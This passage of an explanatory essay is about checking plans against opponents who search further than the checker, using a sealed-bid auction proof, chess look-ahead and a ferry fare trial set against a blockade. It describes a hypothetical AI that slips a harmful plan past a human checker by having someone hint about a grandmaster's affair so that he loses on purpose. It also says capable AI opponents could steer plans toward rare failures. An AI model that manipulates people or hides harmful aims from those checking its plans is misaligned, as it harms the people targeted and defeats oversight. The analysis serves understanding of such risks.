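| £110 | 0 | 0 | −£10 |
| £130 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let *h* be the highest rival bid. The proof has three cases:

- If *h* is below £100, a bid of £100 wins and gains £100 − *h*. Any other bid either wins at the same price or loses and gains nothing.
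- If *h* is above £100, a bid of £100 loses and gains nothing. Any other bid either loses too or wins at a price above £100.
- If *h* is exactly £100, Alice gains nothing whether she wins or loses.

With ten rivals who can each bid any whole number of pounds from 0 to 1,000, there are about 10^30 combinations of bids. The proof covers all of them, whether the rivals are clever or foolish, and whether or not they have agreed their bids in advance.

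If the winner had to pay her own bid, this shortcut would no longer work, because Alice's best bid would depend on what the others bid. She would gain nothing by bidding £100, so she would have to bid less and guess how much less. She should bid £71 if the highest rival bid is £70, but £91 if it is £90.

The proof shows only that no other bid would have been better for Alice, not that she will win. It also assumes that she knows what the painting is worth to her, that the auction has no effect on later dealings, and that the auctioneer is honest. If the highest rival bid is £70 and the auctioneer invents another of £99 after opening Alice's envelope, she pays £29 more than she should. The seller's plan is harder to check than Alice's, because whether the painting will raise at least £90 depends on the actual bids.

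### When the opponent searches further than the checker

A stronger opponent can exploit the limits of a checker's search. *Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices* (Rampal, 2020) reports two experiments in which expert players took advantage of opponents who were bad at reasoning backwards, whether they were told that an opponent was inexperienced or had to infer it from earlier play. Similarly, an opponent who knows that a checker looks four turns ahead can choose a line of play in which the plan fails on the sixth.

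With 35 possible moves per turn, catching up by looking four turns further multiplies the work of a full search by about 1.5 million. Even a searcher who always tries the best move first has to do roughly 1,225 times as much work.

Several arguments for relaxing the check are weaker when the opponent is a capable AI system. The measured limits on human look-ahead don't apply to such systems. Relying on typical cases is also riskier, because an opponent that searches well can steer towards the rare situation where the plan fails, as the adversaries did with KataGo. A margin based on past human opponents may be too narrow. Revising the plan helps less if the opponent acts faster than the planner can respond, or waits until a step can't be undone.

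Unpredictability still limits an AI, though a better forecaster may see somewhat further ahead. Barak and Edelman argue that an AI with long-term goals should be compared with people who have AI tools of their own, and that it wouldn't have a significant advantage over them. As part of their case, they wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, had achieved very limited success outside games and other simple settings. This is out of date, since AI companies now use reinforcement learning to train their leading models for long practical tasks.

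Whether an AI would want to make a harmful reply depends on its goals rather than its ability. Alice's argument about the auction is no weaker against a very capable rival, because it already covers every bid. Such a rival would do better to make one of the argument's assumptions false, for example by bribing the auctioneer.

The AI may also propose the plan. In the same discussion about beating a grandmaster, a reader imagines an AI that advises asking the grandmaster about his trip to Madrid. This looks like small talk to the person checking the plan, but the grandmaster realises that the AI knows about his affair and loses on purpose. Another participant replies that a system doesn't need to scheme like this to play chess very well, so training it to win needn't produce such behaviour. Still, the example shows how a harmful plan can pass a check that considers only moves on the board.

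### A fare trial and a blockade

If the other side has *r* replies that matter at each stage and the plan depends on *k* exchanges, a strategy tree has *r*^*k* lines. The number the checker has to consider depends on whether the other side wants the plan to fail and can find the replies that would defeat it. If the plan is reversible or has a wide margin for error, she can also safely miss some.

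The ferry company's plan to try a lower fare for one month is very different from a government's plan to blockade a disputed island until a rival withdraws its troops:

| Feature | Fare trial | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that matter | 4 | Perhaps 10 at each stage, and others the rival keeps secret |
| Exchanges the plan depends on | 1 | Perhaps 6 |
| Conflict of interest | Partial, since both want to avoid a long fare war | Strong, though both may want to avoid a wider war |
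| Reversibility | The company can restore the old fare | The government can't undo deaths or a wider war |
| Margin | Wide, since one bad month costs little | Narrow, since one open supply route could defeat it |
| Opponent's strength | A few local managers | A military staff with months to prepare |
| Lines in a strategy tree | 4 | 1,000,000 |

The ferry managers can write their four lines on one page, or skip the analysis and try the plan. The government's analysts can't safely learn by trial and error, and their count of the lines is only a rough guess.

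They could make the plan easier to check by stopping only ships that carry weapons, letting food through and announcing exactly what would end the blockade. If that left the rival three replies worth considering at each of three exchanges, the strategy tree would have 27 lines. The analysts could examine all 27 in detail, but they would still need to ask what else the rival might do.
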